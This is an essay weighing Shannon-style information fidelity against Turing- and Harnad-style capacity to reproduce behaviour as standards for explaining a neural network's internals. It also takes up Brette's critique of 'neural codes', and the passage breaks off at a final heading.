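# Should an explanation of a neural network be judged by whether it can reproduce what the network does?

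## What do the two standards measure?

Interpretability researchers try to describe what happens inside a trained neural network as it produces its outputs. They need a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones, and two candidate standards come from much older work. Under the fidelity standard, a reading of a network's internal states is good if it accurately recovers the information they carry. Under the capacity standard, an explanation is good if a system designed from it can do everything the explained system can do.

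The fidelity standard comes from Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, and the capacity standard comes from Alan Turing. In *Codes, communication and cognition*, a short commentary on a neuroscience article, Harnad (2019) writes that Shannon dealt with how faithfully a signal arrives, while Turing dealt with what algorithms can do. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, was writing about people and animals, so applying his standard to the insides of artificial networks extends his view.

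### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. A small network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, receives each picture as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer of 100 units passes 100 activations to the next layer, which uses them as its input. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest total.

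The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a great many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still vary with the input. A language model works the same way. Its input is a sequence of word fragments, its output is a score for every fragment that might come next, and it has billions of weights or more.

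Anyone with the file can print every weight, but a list of weights is not a description that a person can use. Even the digit network has 79,400 weights, and a single one means little because its effect on the answer depends on the activation it multiplies and on all the arithmetic that follows. Different lists can also produce the same behaviour. Reordering the 100 units of the first layer, while keeping each unit's connections with it, does not change the outputs, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings.

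Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even while able to predict some of the machine's behaviour. Interpretability research tries to reduce that ignorance, partly because developers want to know whether a network that does well in tests uses a method that will also work elsewhere.

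### How much of a signal survives

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) posed a problem for telephone and telegraph engineers about how much of a message gets through a noisy channel. A source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, the signal passes through a channel where noise may corrupt it, and a receiver tries to reconstruct the message for its destination. What mattered to Shannon about a message was that the source selected it from a set of possible messages. The more uncertain the selection, the more information there is to send.

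Entropy measures that openness. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The number has a practical meaning, which McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2018), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, set out for neuroscientists: it is the smallest average number of binary digits per outcome that will record a long run of independent outcomes without loss.

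Now let Y be something related to X, such as the received version of a transmitted symbol. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

A card drawn at random from a full pack has an uncertainty of log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Learning its suit reduces the uncertainty to log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, so the suit carries exactly 2 bits of information about the card.

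Suppose a source sends zeros and ones with equal probability over a noisy channel that flips each with a probability of 10%. Nine in ten arrive intact, but the channel delivers less than 0.9 bits per symbol because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon explained this with a 1% error rate and 1,000 symbols a second. That channel delivers 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten expected errors. Subtracting errors would also credit a channel of pure noise with 500 bits a second, since half the symbols would match by chance, even though the recipient could do equally well by flipping a coin.

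For the 10% channel the calculation runs as follows. Before anything arrives, H(X) is 1 bit. When a 0 arrives, the probability that the source sent a 0 is 0.9 and the probability that it sent a 1 is 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The same reasoning applies to a received 1, with the symbols swapped. Hence I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. As McDonnell and colleagues point out, reliably delivering 1,000 source bits therefore takes just over 1,883 transmitted bits, with a suitable code. Shannon proved that for the receiver to correct all but a tiny fraction of the errors, an observer who could see both ends of the line would have to supply the missing 0.469 bits per symbol. So 90% accuracy corresponds here to little more than half of the information.

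One more result matters a good deal for networks. Suppose some process produces Z from Y and has no other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information about the original. Someone who already has Y learns nothing further about X from Z, because everything in Z came from Y or from unrelated noise. Y and Z together therefore give exactly as much information about X as Y does, and Z alone cannot give more than the pair. If the output of the 10% channel goes through a second channel like it, a bit arrives wrong when exactly one of the two flips it, which happens 18% of the time. The information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Shannon's 1948 paper contains a closely related theorem that a finite-state device cannot put out more entropy per unit of time than its source puts in.

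The layers of a network form a chain of this sort, provided one counts everything that each stage passes forward. No layer can hold more information about the input than the stage before it. Nor can a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations, recover more than the activations contain. This makes it hard to explain a network by measuring information alone, because the information about whether a photograph shows a dog is greatest in the raw pixels. The layers discard some of it and rearrange the rest into a form that the last layer can use. Mutual information does not measure this rearrangement, because it counts a fact in full however hard the fact is to extract.

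It also doesn't measure meaning, and Shannon intended this. He acknowledged that messages often refer to things in the world, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, explained that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equal as information, though he added that the engineering might still matter to questions of meaning. McDonnell and colleagues are stricter about borrowing the mathematics. They warn that entropy and mutual information got their names because they answered particular questions about communication, and that it takes a separate argument to show that they mean anything elsewhere. High mutual information between an activation and some property of the input shows that the two are statistically related, but not that the activation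 represents that property in the network's own working.

### Two ideas that go under Turing's name

The older standard is a definition of computation. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) reduced what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper to its basic steps. His machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. The scanned symbol and the current condition together determine the machine's next step, in which it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

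Turing's first example machine has four conditions. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, on alternate squares. The rules refer only to marks and positions, not to what the marks might stand for. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine that computes the same sequence as any other such machine, given a coded description of that machine on its tape.

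A neural network running on a digital computer also computes in this sense. But the rules at that level, multiply and add, are the same for every network of a given design, so knowing them does little to explain how one network recognises digits and another translates French.

The other idea is a test from the 1950 paper. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both and receives typewritten replies. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more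 than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Typewritten answers keep looks, voices and inner workings out of the comparison. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, which is too small by 100. Turing did not comment on the error, but it suits a game in which, he assumed, the machine's best strategy is to answer as a person naturally would. He also raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

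That reply is adequate if we want to know whether a machine can think, but less satisfactory if we want to know how a particular system works, because then we are asking about the difference in method.

### The same outputs, or the same steps

Cognitive scientists call this the difference between weak and strong equivalence. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence concerns the states a system goes through to produce its behaviour and the rules that take it from one state to the next. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence formally. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and if, in any system that can run both, every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart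 in the other, and the counterparts occur in the same order.

Two sorting programs show the difference between weak and strong equivalence. One finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place, and repeats this with the remaining numbers. It turns 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 4, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3, 4. The other cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the front numbers. It turns 4, 1 and 3, 2 into 1, 4 and 2, 3, and then into 1, 2, 3, 4. The programs are weakly equivalent because they return the same answer for every list, but they are not strongly equivalent because their intermediate states do not correspond.

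The programs produce the same sorted lists, but their running times might distinguish them. On 1,000 numbers, the swapping program makes 499,500 comparisons and the merging program makes fewer than 9,000. Psychologists have long relied on timing because they cannot look up the steps of a mental process. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed people between one and six digits and then asked whether a given digit had been among them. Correct answers alone would not have shown how people searched their memory, but the response times gave some evidence. People took longer to answer as the list grew, which suggests that they scanned it in memory. The digit's position in the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that they scanned to the end even after finding a match.

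Even weak equivalence is hard to establish, because it covers all inputs and a test covers only some of them. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan in which a computer calculates (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. The product is zero for the inputs 1 to 5, so the computer returns each of them unchanged. An observer who tested only those inputs would conclude that the computer copies its input, but for 6 it returns 126.

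Strong equivalence is hard to judge because it requires deciding what counts as one step. Two merging programs may match stage by stage even though one compares two numbers in one operation and the other compares them digit by digit. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, held that whether they are the same procedure depends on which operations a theory treats as basic. He also held that reaction times, eye movements or patterns of error can show that an apparently simple operation has smaller steps inside it, but not that the analysis has gone far enough. Unlike a psychologist, someone who studies an artificial network can record every activation between input and output, but they must still divide the recording into meaningful steps, which is a large part of the work.

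Should an explanation of a neural network be judged by how accurately it recovers the information in the network's internal states, or by whether someone could use it to build a system that does what the network does? If building is the better test, does the new system only need to give the same outputs, or must it also reach them by the same steps?

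## What must an explanation be able to do, according to Harnad?

Harnad's standard starts from the heart. Scientists know, to a close approximation, how it pumps blood. Part of the proof, Harnad writes in his 2019 commentary, is that engineers can build a synthetic heart based on their hypotheses about the real one, connect it to the real heart's inputs and outputs, and see whether it pumps. If it does, it passes what he calls the Turing Test for cardiac function.

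The qualification "part of" matters because a device can pump blood without working as a heart does. Some heart patients live with an implanted rotary pump that pushes blood in a steady stream, and a doctor may be unable to find their pulse. The pump's success is no evidence about how heart muscle contracts. A working device supports a hypothesis about the heart only if the hypothesis guided its design. Even then, it shows only that the proposed mechanism is enough to pump blood, not that the heart uses it.

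Harnad compares the brain to the heart and says that it pumps the capacity for behaviour. The equivalent of the artificial heart is therefore a system with that whole capacity. He takes from Turing the rule that you have an explanation if you can design a system that does everything a human being can do, so well that people cannot tell its performance from a human being's. He sees no need to define first which human capacities are cognitive. A designer can leave out capacities that are not cognitive, such as the pumping of the heart, unless cognition turns out to depend on them.

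In *Minds, Brains and Turing*, Harnad (2012) says that an explanation of a capacity is an account of what causes it, and that researchers test the account by designing a machine that has the capacity too.

This is a much harder test than Turing's party game. Turing's prediction concerned five minutes of questioning, but in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), Harnad regards fooling some people for one session as scientifically meaningless. His candidate must keep up its performance with any number of people, for a lifetime if necessary. It must really have the capacity, and its performance must also seem human to other humans, who may notice oddities that a checklist of abilities would miss. It does not have to match any particular person. In 2025, replying to students on the course page *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game*, Harnad said that cognitive science tries to explain generic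 capacity, the kinds of thing that any normal human being can do.

### Feeling, meaning and the need for a robot

People also feel something when they have a toothache or understand a sentence. Harnad, like Turing, leaves feeling out of the test, although he thinks it is real. The test cannot detect feeling because observers can check only what a candidate does. Even if a robot that passed did feel, he argues, nobody could explain what its feelings contributed, because a complete account of the causes of its behaviour would leave no role for them. His standard therefore applies only to explanations of what systems do. This limit matters little if the question is how a network computes its outputs.

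Turing's test used only typewritten messages, which Harnad thinks is too narrow. One of his reasons comes from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Suppose a computer program could exchange letters in Chinese for a lifetime without arousing suspicion. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could memorise the program's rules and carry them out himself. He would manipulate strings of characters by shape alone and send back suitable replies without understanding a word. The program is the same whoever or whatever runs it, so if running it were all there is to understanding Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese, which he does not.

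Harnad concludes that Searle's thought experiment counts against the idea that computation alone amounts to understanding, and that it applies only to candidates that are nothing but a program. He concedes that it isn't a proof, because carrying out the rules might create a second mind in Searle's head that does understand Chinese, though he finds this idea far-fetched.

Searle lacks a connection between the characters and the things they stand for, which Harnad calls the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1994), in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who looks up *ban-ma*, the word for a zebra, finds the Chinese for "striped horse", and looking up those words leads only to more characters. A system that can recognise and handle some things directly can connect words to them,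 and can then learn further words from descriptions. To do this, it needs a robot's senses and limbs, which a letter-writing program lacks.

Harnad also has a simpler reason that does not depend on any view about meaning. People can do far more than write letters, and his standard covers everything they can do. A pen pal who never commented on the photographs in your letters would soon seem odd. This reason applies to any system one might want to explain, with or without a mind.

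### How much of the original a model must match

In the 2001 paper, Harnad arranges the possible tests in a Turing hierarchy. The lowest level, t1, requires a model to reproduce only a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. The small t stands for "toy", and Harnad placed every then existing model of the mind at this level. A T2 candidate has all of our verbal ability, and a T3 candidate also has all of our bodily ability. A T4 candidate's insides must also work as ours do, closely enough that surgeons could swap parts between it and us at any scale, although the parts may be synthetic. A T5 candidate is made of the same biological molecules as we are and matches us in every physical respect. The borders between levels are not perfectly sharp. For example, blushing depends on processes inside the body but is visible to other people, and Harnad is inclined to count it under T3.

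Higher levels leave fewer possible mechanisms, or in Harnad's terms fewer degrees of freedom. He argues that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of a system's ability than all of it, because anything that produces the whole must also produce the fragment. A chess program needs nothing that would help it tell a joke or tie a shoelace, so a successful one is weak evidence about how people play chess. On the 2025 course page, Harnad says there may be many recipes for playing the video game Pong, but probably fewer for playing both Pong and chess, and far fewer for also passing T2.

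Suppose a device receives three binary digits and returns one. It has eight possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables of answers. If we require the right answers to four of the inputs, 2⁴ = 16 tables remain, and if we require all eight, only one does. But any number of mechanisms can produce that table. Requiring a model to match more of the behaviour therefore brings it closer to weak equivalence, but not necessarily to strong equivalence, because its steps may still differ from those of the system it models.

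Harnad also expects that requiring an explanation to reproduce the whole ability will narrow down the possible mechanisms, but this depends on how the component abilities are combined. A programmer can join any Pong program to any chess program with a switch that starts whichever one is needed. The combined program plays both games, but adding chess rules out no method of playing Pong. The range of possible mechanisms does narrow if the abilities have to share machinery, or if the system is too small to hold a separate part for each. Harnad has a reason to expect sharing in people, since he thinks our use of words draws on our ability to recognise and handle the things the words refer to. He also allows that some toy models might be self-sufficient modules, which could survive as components of the full system.

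Several explanations can completely match what a system does. Harnad regards this underdetermination as normal in science. Physicists who had explained every observation, past and future, might still have three theories that fit. They could prefer the one with the fewest adjustable quantities, but they would have no further data to show that it was true. By then, he adds, it would make no practical difference which theory was right.

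### Nine candidates

Harnad applies the same reasoning to minds in an imaginary tournament with nine man-made candidates, all able to pass T3. Three work differently from us inside. Another three work like us inside but are made of synthetic materials, so they pass T4 and fail T5. The last three match us molecule for molecule and differ from one another only in their designers' final theories of physics. Harnad supposes that you have known all nine for 40 years, consider them close friends, and learn today that people made them. He asks which of them you could safely deprive of civil rights.

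Harnad's answer is none of them, because everything that led you to believe they had minds applies to all nine. He concludes that T3 is decisive and that, as far as we can judge, differences above that level matter as little to having a mind as the differences between the three theories of physics.

The tournament is a good argument about minds and rights, but it does not settle how far an explanation should go. Three of the nine friends work differently from us internally, so their blueprints could badly mislead a physiologist who wanted to know how human memory works.

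Harnad's other reasons for aiming at T3 are more practical. In 1994, he pointed out that we already know roughly what people can do, while we know much less about the brain. Many facts about the brain may be irrelevant to those abilities, and he thought none of the facts known by then had helped anyone reproduce them. People also judge one another's minds by behaviour, without examining the brain. Similarly, natural selection could not select between two mechanisms that gave an organism exactly the same abilities. He acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with his case for T3 over T4.

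Harnad (1994) argues in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* that T4 is overdetermined, meaning that it may demand likeness in properties that are irrelevant to cognition. T5 demands even more. Some internal details must be essential and others inessential, but researchers cannot know in advance which are which. He therefore advises them to try to match the behaviour and learn from the difficulty of doing so which internal functions matter. For instance, a certain brain chemical would matter if no candidate could pass T3 without it.

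The 2001 paper gives a medical example of the same priority. A doctor sees a single active nucleus in the brain of a patient who otherwise seems dead. The doctor can take the activity as a sign of life because earlier patients with the same activity later recovered and repeated what people had said at their bedside. Without those recoveries, the activity would be hard to interpret.

Some of Harnad's recent blog posts give T4 a larger role. In *Exchange with ChatGPT on the “Easy” and “Hard” Problem of Cognitive Science*, he names T4 as the test for a finished model of cognition and equates passing it with meeting all the evidence science could ask for. *K-Selection, Life History, and the Evolution of Empathy* includes a 2026 exchange about an essay on AI consciousness. In it, Harnad suggests that if nothing could pass T3 for a lifetime without passing some or all of T4, then T4 would come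 closer to the grounds on which we credit one another with minds.

Harnad still puts behaviour first, however. He told students in 2025 that T4 and T5 matter to cognitive science only where a candidate needs them to pass T2 or T3. In a blog post answering a student's question, he likewise treats internal correlates as things to adjust and test, and judges them only by whether they help explain what organisms can do. He also still argues for a robot in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), because he holds that grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as sense them. He says language models get by without it only by "cheating" with text that grounded people wrote.

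### The levels applied to a trained network

Harnad devised his levels for people and other animals. The extension to trained networks in the last column of the table is not his.

| Level | What a candidate must share with a person | A possible counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of ability, such as chess | The same outputs on one task, such as adding two numbers |
| T2 and T3 | All verbal ability (T2), or all verbal and bodily ability (T3) | The same outputs for every possible input |
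| T4 | Internal function, in any material | The same internal steps, with parts that play the same roles |
| T5 | Every physical respect | The same weights, number for number |

T2 and T3 share a row because a network's abilities extend only as far as its inputs and outputs, which may be text in and text out, or camera images in and motor commands out. The whole ability covers every input the network could receive, and even a small network has a great many possible inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit can have 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures. Nobody can test them all, so in practice a claim to have matched a network's whole behaviour rests on a sample or on a mathematical proof.

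Harnad's test is easier to apply to a trained network in some respects. Harnad wants real hearts and real robots because a simulated aeroplane does not fly. But a trained network is already a computation, so a program that gives the same answers about handwritten digits really does recognise them. A computer can also compare the two sets of outputs number by number, without a human judge.

The order of difficulty also changes, because T5 is the hardest level to reach for a human being but takes only one command for a network. Anyone with the file can copy every weight, and the copy will pass all the lower levels too. Whoever makes the copy may understand nothing about how the network works. Passing a level can therefore support an explanation only if someone used that explanation to design the candidate, a condition that Harnad also imposes.

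Networks also provide a clear case of overdetermination. A copy of the digit network with its first-layer units reordered gives the same outputs, but it would fail T5 even though the order of the units has nothing to do with how the network recognises digits.

T4 is harder to define. If the units in that layer replace negative totals with zero, researchers can double all the weights leading into one unit and halve all those leading out of it without changing the network's outputs. The unit's activation doubles whenever it is above zero, but the next layer receives exactly what it did before. Most people would probably say that the network still works in the same way. To use T4 as a test, researchers therefore have to decide which internal differences count, much as they have to decide what counts as one step when they compare two procedures.

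### A question about this network

Harnad begins with an ability that nobody knows how to produce and asks what kind of system could produce it. He can leave the internals open as long as the candidate does everything that a person does. Interpretability researchers already have a system with the ability. They can run it, copy it and record every activation, but they want to know how this particular network produces the ability. An exact copy would reproduce the network's outputs without explaining them. The researchers are looking for a match closer to T4, the level at which Harnad thinks the demands become excessive.

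Harnad shows why the difference matters with an imaginary airliner that does everything an ordinary one does, but stays in the air using internal magnets that attract and repel distant objects. He counts it as equivalent to the ordinary airliner at T3 and different at T4. An airline might choose between the two on cost. But anyone who wanted to know how ordinary airliners fly would need to learn about wings, so the magnetic one would be a poor guide.

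A student raised a similar objection on the 2025 course page, arguing that someone could fill a doorframe with metal sheets, lift them with an electric pulley, and get something that does everything a door does without learning anything about hinges. Harnad replied that there can be more than one way to do a thing, and that the student was worrying about the uncertainty of all scientific explanation. This is a reasonable answer when behaviour is the only evidence. But anyone can look at a door's hinges, and anyone who has a network's file can look at its activations, so two models that give the same outputs may not fit all the evidence equally well.

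Several of Harnad's practical reasons for preferring T3 also don't apply well to neural networks. He could say that people's behaviour was familiar and the brain obscure, but a network's internal record is complete and its full behaviour is too large to survey. How people judge one another's minds is irrelevant to how a network adds numbers. His warning about irrelevant details still applies, as the reordered units show. His point about evolution roughly applies too, because a training program that measures only output errors gives the same score to any two mechanisms with the same outputs, unless its designers add a penalty for something internal, such as large weights.

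Harnad describes looking inside small networks that he and his colleagues trained in the early 1990s. The networks first learned to reproduce the lengths of twelve different lines, and then to sort the lines into short, medium and long. Each network had three units between input and output, so the activations for each line could be plotted as a point inside a cube. In the first stage the points moved as far apart as they could. In the second, points in the same category moved closer together and points in different categories moved further apart. Harnad's explanation was that flat boundaries divided the cube into three regions, and each point had to move to the correct side of them.

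People show a similar effect. In another of Harnad's experiments, volunteers learned by trial and error to attribute computer-made textures to one painter or another. Afterwards, they rated textures by the same painter as more alike, and those by different painters as less alike, than did volunteers who had only looked at the textures. Harnad studied the network's activations because he was using it as a toy model of human learning, but he still explained what the network did by describing what happened between its input and its output.

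Harnad's recent posts do not discuss how to explain a trained network's internals. The closest he comes is a comment on systems that report their own internal states, which he says include both burglar alarms and language models. His main point is that such reports are not evidence of feeling. He adds that the verbal skill with which language models make these reports is "remarkable (and so far unexplained)", even though engineers have built systems that have it.

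## Is it a mistake to call internal activity a code?

Harnad's 2019 commentary was one of 27 replies to *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Neuroscientists often measure how many brief electrical pulses, or spikes, a neuron produces each second. If this firing rate changes with the direction of a sound, they say that the neuron encodes the direction and that other parts of the brain decode it. Brette, himself a neuroscientist, thinks this language is often misleading. Interpretability researchers talk about activations in much the same way.

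### Brette's complaints

One of Brette's complaints is that a neuron's activity has the meaning an experimenter gives it only under the conditions of the experiment, and the activity doesn't indicate what those conditions were. His response to the commentaries, *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), discusses cells in the brainstem whose firing rate varies with the difference in loudness between the two ears. Mammals use that difference to locate high-pitched sounds. But the rate also varies with the overall loudness of the sound, its mix of frequencies and the delay between the ears. Suppose an experimenter holds all of these constant and finds that the cell fires 50 spikes a second when a sound is 30 degrees to the left. Outside the laboratory, a louder sound from another direction might also produce 50 spikes a second. The experimenter can work out the direction because she knows how loud the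 sound was, which she couldn't determine from the firing rate alone.

In 2018, Franken and colleagues corrected decades of research on these cells. They found that experimenters had mistakenly recorded from local cells instead of the ones that send signals to other areas, which are easy to miss because they fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. Brette blames the appeal of the idea of a neural code. Researchers had found a signal they could read, but the neighbouring cells were sending a different one to other areas.

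He also complains that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its signals stand for. A dot and a dash mean the letter A to a person who has the Morse table. An experimenter has the equivalent of the table because she chose the stimuli, but an animal has only its own activity, so it has to learn about the world from how its sensations relate to one another and to its movements. Nor is activity a code just because it correlates with something. Heart cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, but few people would say that they encode running speed.

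Brette's last complaint is that talk of codes misrepresents how causes work in the brain. It suggests a chain from stimulus to code to decoder to behaviour, whereas neurons act on one another continuously and an animal's movements change what it senses next. He illustrates this with an advertisement for public transport in Greater Manchester that showed three gears, each meshing with the other two. Any two would turn, but all three together jam because meshed gears turn in opposite directions. If the first goes clockwise and the second anticlockwise, the third would have to go both ways at once. Brette doubts that anyone could tell a working set of gears from a jammed one by studying the gears two at a time.

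The gear example is a good argument against studying parts in isolation, but a weaker one against studying parts at all. Knowing which gears touch, and that touching gears turn in opposite directions, is enough to predict the jam.

Brette's other example is harder to answer. An office has twelve employees and a car park with ten spaces. The boss notices that people who arrive early always find a space. If one of the latecomers starts arriving earlier, she finds a space too, so observation and experiment both support his view that arriving early gets you a space. He concludes that everyone should get up earlier. But if they all did, two would still have nowhere to park. Researchers who change one activation at a time could make the same mistake, because a true causal finding about one part may give a wrong idea of how the whole works.

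### In defence of codes and parts

The psychologist Randy Gallistel took the opposite view in his commentary. He holds that nobody can understand a computing machine without knowing its code, and he thinks the brain is a computing machine. One of his examples is an animal that navigates by the sun. To fly due west when the sun is in the south, it must keep the sun 90 degrees to its left. Gallistel infers that the animal's brain subtracts the direction of the sun from the direction of travel, and must therefore encode both directions.

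Brette replies that the evidence is all about behaviour. It shows that the animal flies as if its brain did the subtraction, but a remembered list of sun positions for each hour and destination might steer it just as well. In the terms that Pylyshyn and Buller use, Gallistel has evidence for weak equivalence and draws a conclusion about strong equivalence. Brette's reply shows that Gallistel needs evidence from inside the brain, but leaves open whether he is right about it.

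Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend explaining a system by dividing it into parts with simpler jobs. They take Brette to claim that only the whole organism has a function, and they reply that biologists routinely assign functions to organs, saying that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it. A psychological ability can likewise consist of simpler abilities, which consist of simpler ones still, until the simplest parts do nothing that requires psychology. They also see no conflict between simple links and a complicated whole. Each pair of parts may be linked in one direction while the whole system contains loops, and engineers routinely approximate continuous systems with step-by-step ones. Brette answers that this misses the point of the gears example. But Barack and Jaegle can accept that the arrangement of the parts matters, so long as the parts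 still have jobs within it.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) at the AI company DeepMind mostly sided with Brette because, they report, ideas about codes had done little to guide recent progress in AI. Their main example is AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go. Its designers specified its goal, how it interacts with its environment, how it plans and how it learns, but they didn't need to decide what its internal activity should stand for. Santoro and colleagues still think it useful to analyse such activity after training. For instance, researchers who trained networks to navigate found that some units had come to behave like grid cells without being designed to. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

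This is good evidence that engineers can produce an ability without knowing the code, but it isn't evidence that they can explain the resulting network without knowing the code. Knowing how they had trained AlphaGo didn't mean its designers knew why it played one move rather than another.

### What Harnad objects to

Harnad agrees with Brette that it is a mistake to think of the brain's activity as a message for a reader inside the head, like a telegraph operator taking down Morse code. The reader would be a homunculus, a little person whose own understanding would need explaining, and giving it another reader would only repeat the problem. Harnad writes that there is just a causal process that gives the organism its abilities, with nobody at the receiving end.

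But Harnad doesn't think the word "code" commits anyone to this mistake. He calls it "harmless" for activity along the pathways that lead in from the senses, because Shannon's theory doesn't require anyone to understand the signal. To show that the dispute is about more than a word, Harnad says, Brette would have to find a substantial ability that nobody could explain causally while insisting on calling the activity a code. Even the ability to detect the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other would be enough. As in his argument about the artificial heart, Harnad's standard is whether we can explain what the system does.

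Harnad also raises the homunculus objection against Brette, who rejects codes but wants to keep internal representations. Harnad asks, "representation of what, to whom?" He has the same doubt about the phrase "internal model".

Brette concedes that the optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it makes sense to ask how efficiently signals pass through it. He would not extend this to a category such as trees, because the mind may construct the category rather than receive it from outside. He thinks his critics assume that representation has to be an encoding, whereas he regards it as a process. He borrows a scene from the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone around her freezes. Their brains stay in exactly the same state until she twitches it again, but it seems wrong to say that they go on having the same experience. Brette concludes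 that perceiving is something a brain does over time, not a state for some inner observer to look at.

His response does not identify the ability that Harnad asked for. It shows instead that the language of codes can mislead researchers, as it may have done with the brainstem cells. But Harnad's test is lenient, because the language of codes could lead researchers to study the wrong cells for decades and still pass, as long as the right explanation remained possible.

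### A channel code, a cipher and a program

Part of the trouble is that "code" has several meanings. Harnad points out that Shannon's theory of communication is not about cryptography, and even less about interpreting algorithms or languages.

Engineers use a channel code to get messages through noise. If a channel flips 10% of binary digits, sending each digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8%. The sender and receiver both know the rule in advance, and neither needs to know what the digits mean. A cipher hides a message from people who don't have the key, and a codebreaker succeeds by recovering the text that somebody wrote. A program is a set of rules that a machine carries out. Turing's first example machine prints its zeros and ones whether or not anyone understands its rules.

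A trained network is most like a program, since its weights determine every step it takes, although no programmer wrote them. Researchers who try to read its activations work more like codebreakers, but they have no original message to check their answer against, so they have to supply the labels themselves. When they measure how much information about the input survives in a layer, they treat the earlier layers as a channel, although the function of those layers is to discard and rearrange information rather than deliver it intact.

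### The hall of mirrors

Harnad warned in 1994 that a coherent interpretation can deceive us. Once a set of symbols can be interpreted systematically, we find it hard not to see the meaning as belonging to the symbols. Each further symbol that fits seems to confirm the interpretation, when we are only seeing the interpretation reflected back. He called this the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. We risk the same mistake if we trust a reading of a network because it makes sense of one activation after another, as codebreakers trust a key because a wrong one would usually produce gibberish.

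Harnad describes a conversation with Chris Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life. Langton asked him to imagine a computer simulation that began with the chemistry of the early Earth and ran through all of evolution, up to their own conversation. If the simulation left out no property of life, Langton asked, how could Harnad deny that it was alive? Harnad replied that it would still consist of symbols that people could interpret as living things. Nobody thinks a simulated forest fire is burning, because anyone can check that it isn't hot. We have no such check for life or understanding, so nothing stops us from believing the interpretation.

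Harnad accepts that such a simulation could be right about everything it modelled, so he thinks accuracy is not enough to show that the meaning is in the system. His solution is again a robot, whose grounded symbols would not need an interpreter.

A more ordinary danger is that a researcher can stretch an interpretation of a network to fit any result. Suppose she labels a pattern of activations "anger" because it appears when the network processes furious letters. When it also appears for a polite complaint, she calls that suppressed anger, and when it appears for a description of a thunderstorm, she calls that angry weather. She could guard against this by listing beforehand the inputs for which the pattern should not appear. Even if all her predictions came true, she would know only that the pattern correlates with anger, and not yet whether the network uses it.

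### Who reads a network's activations?

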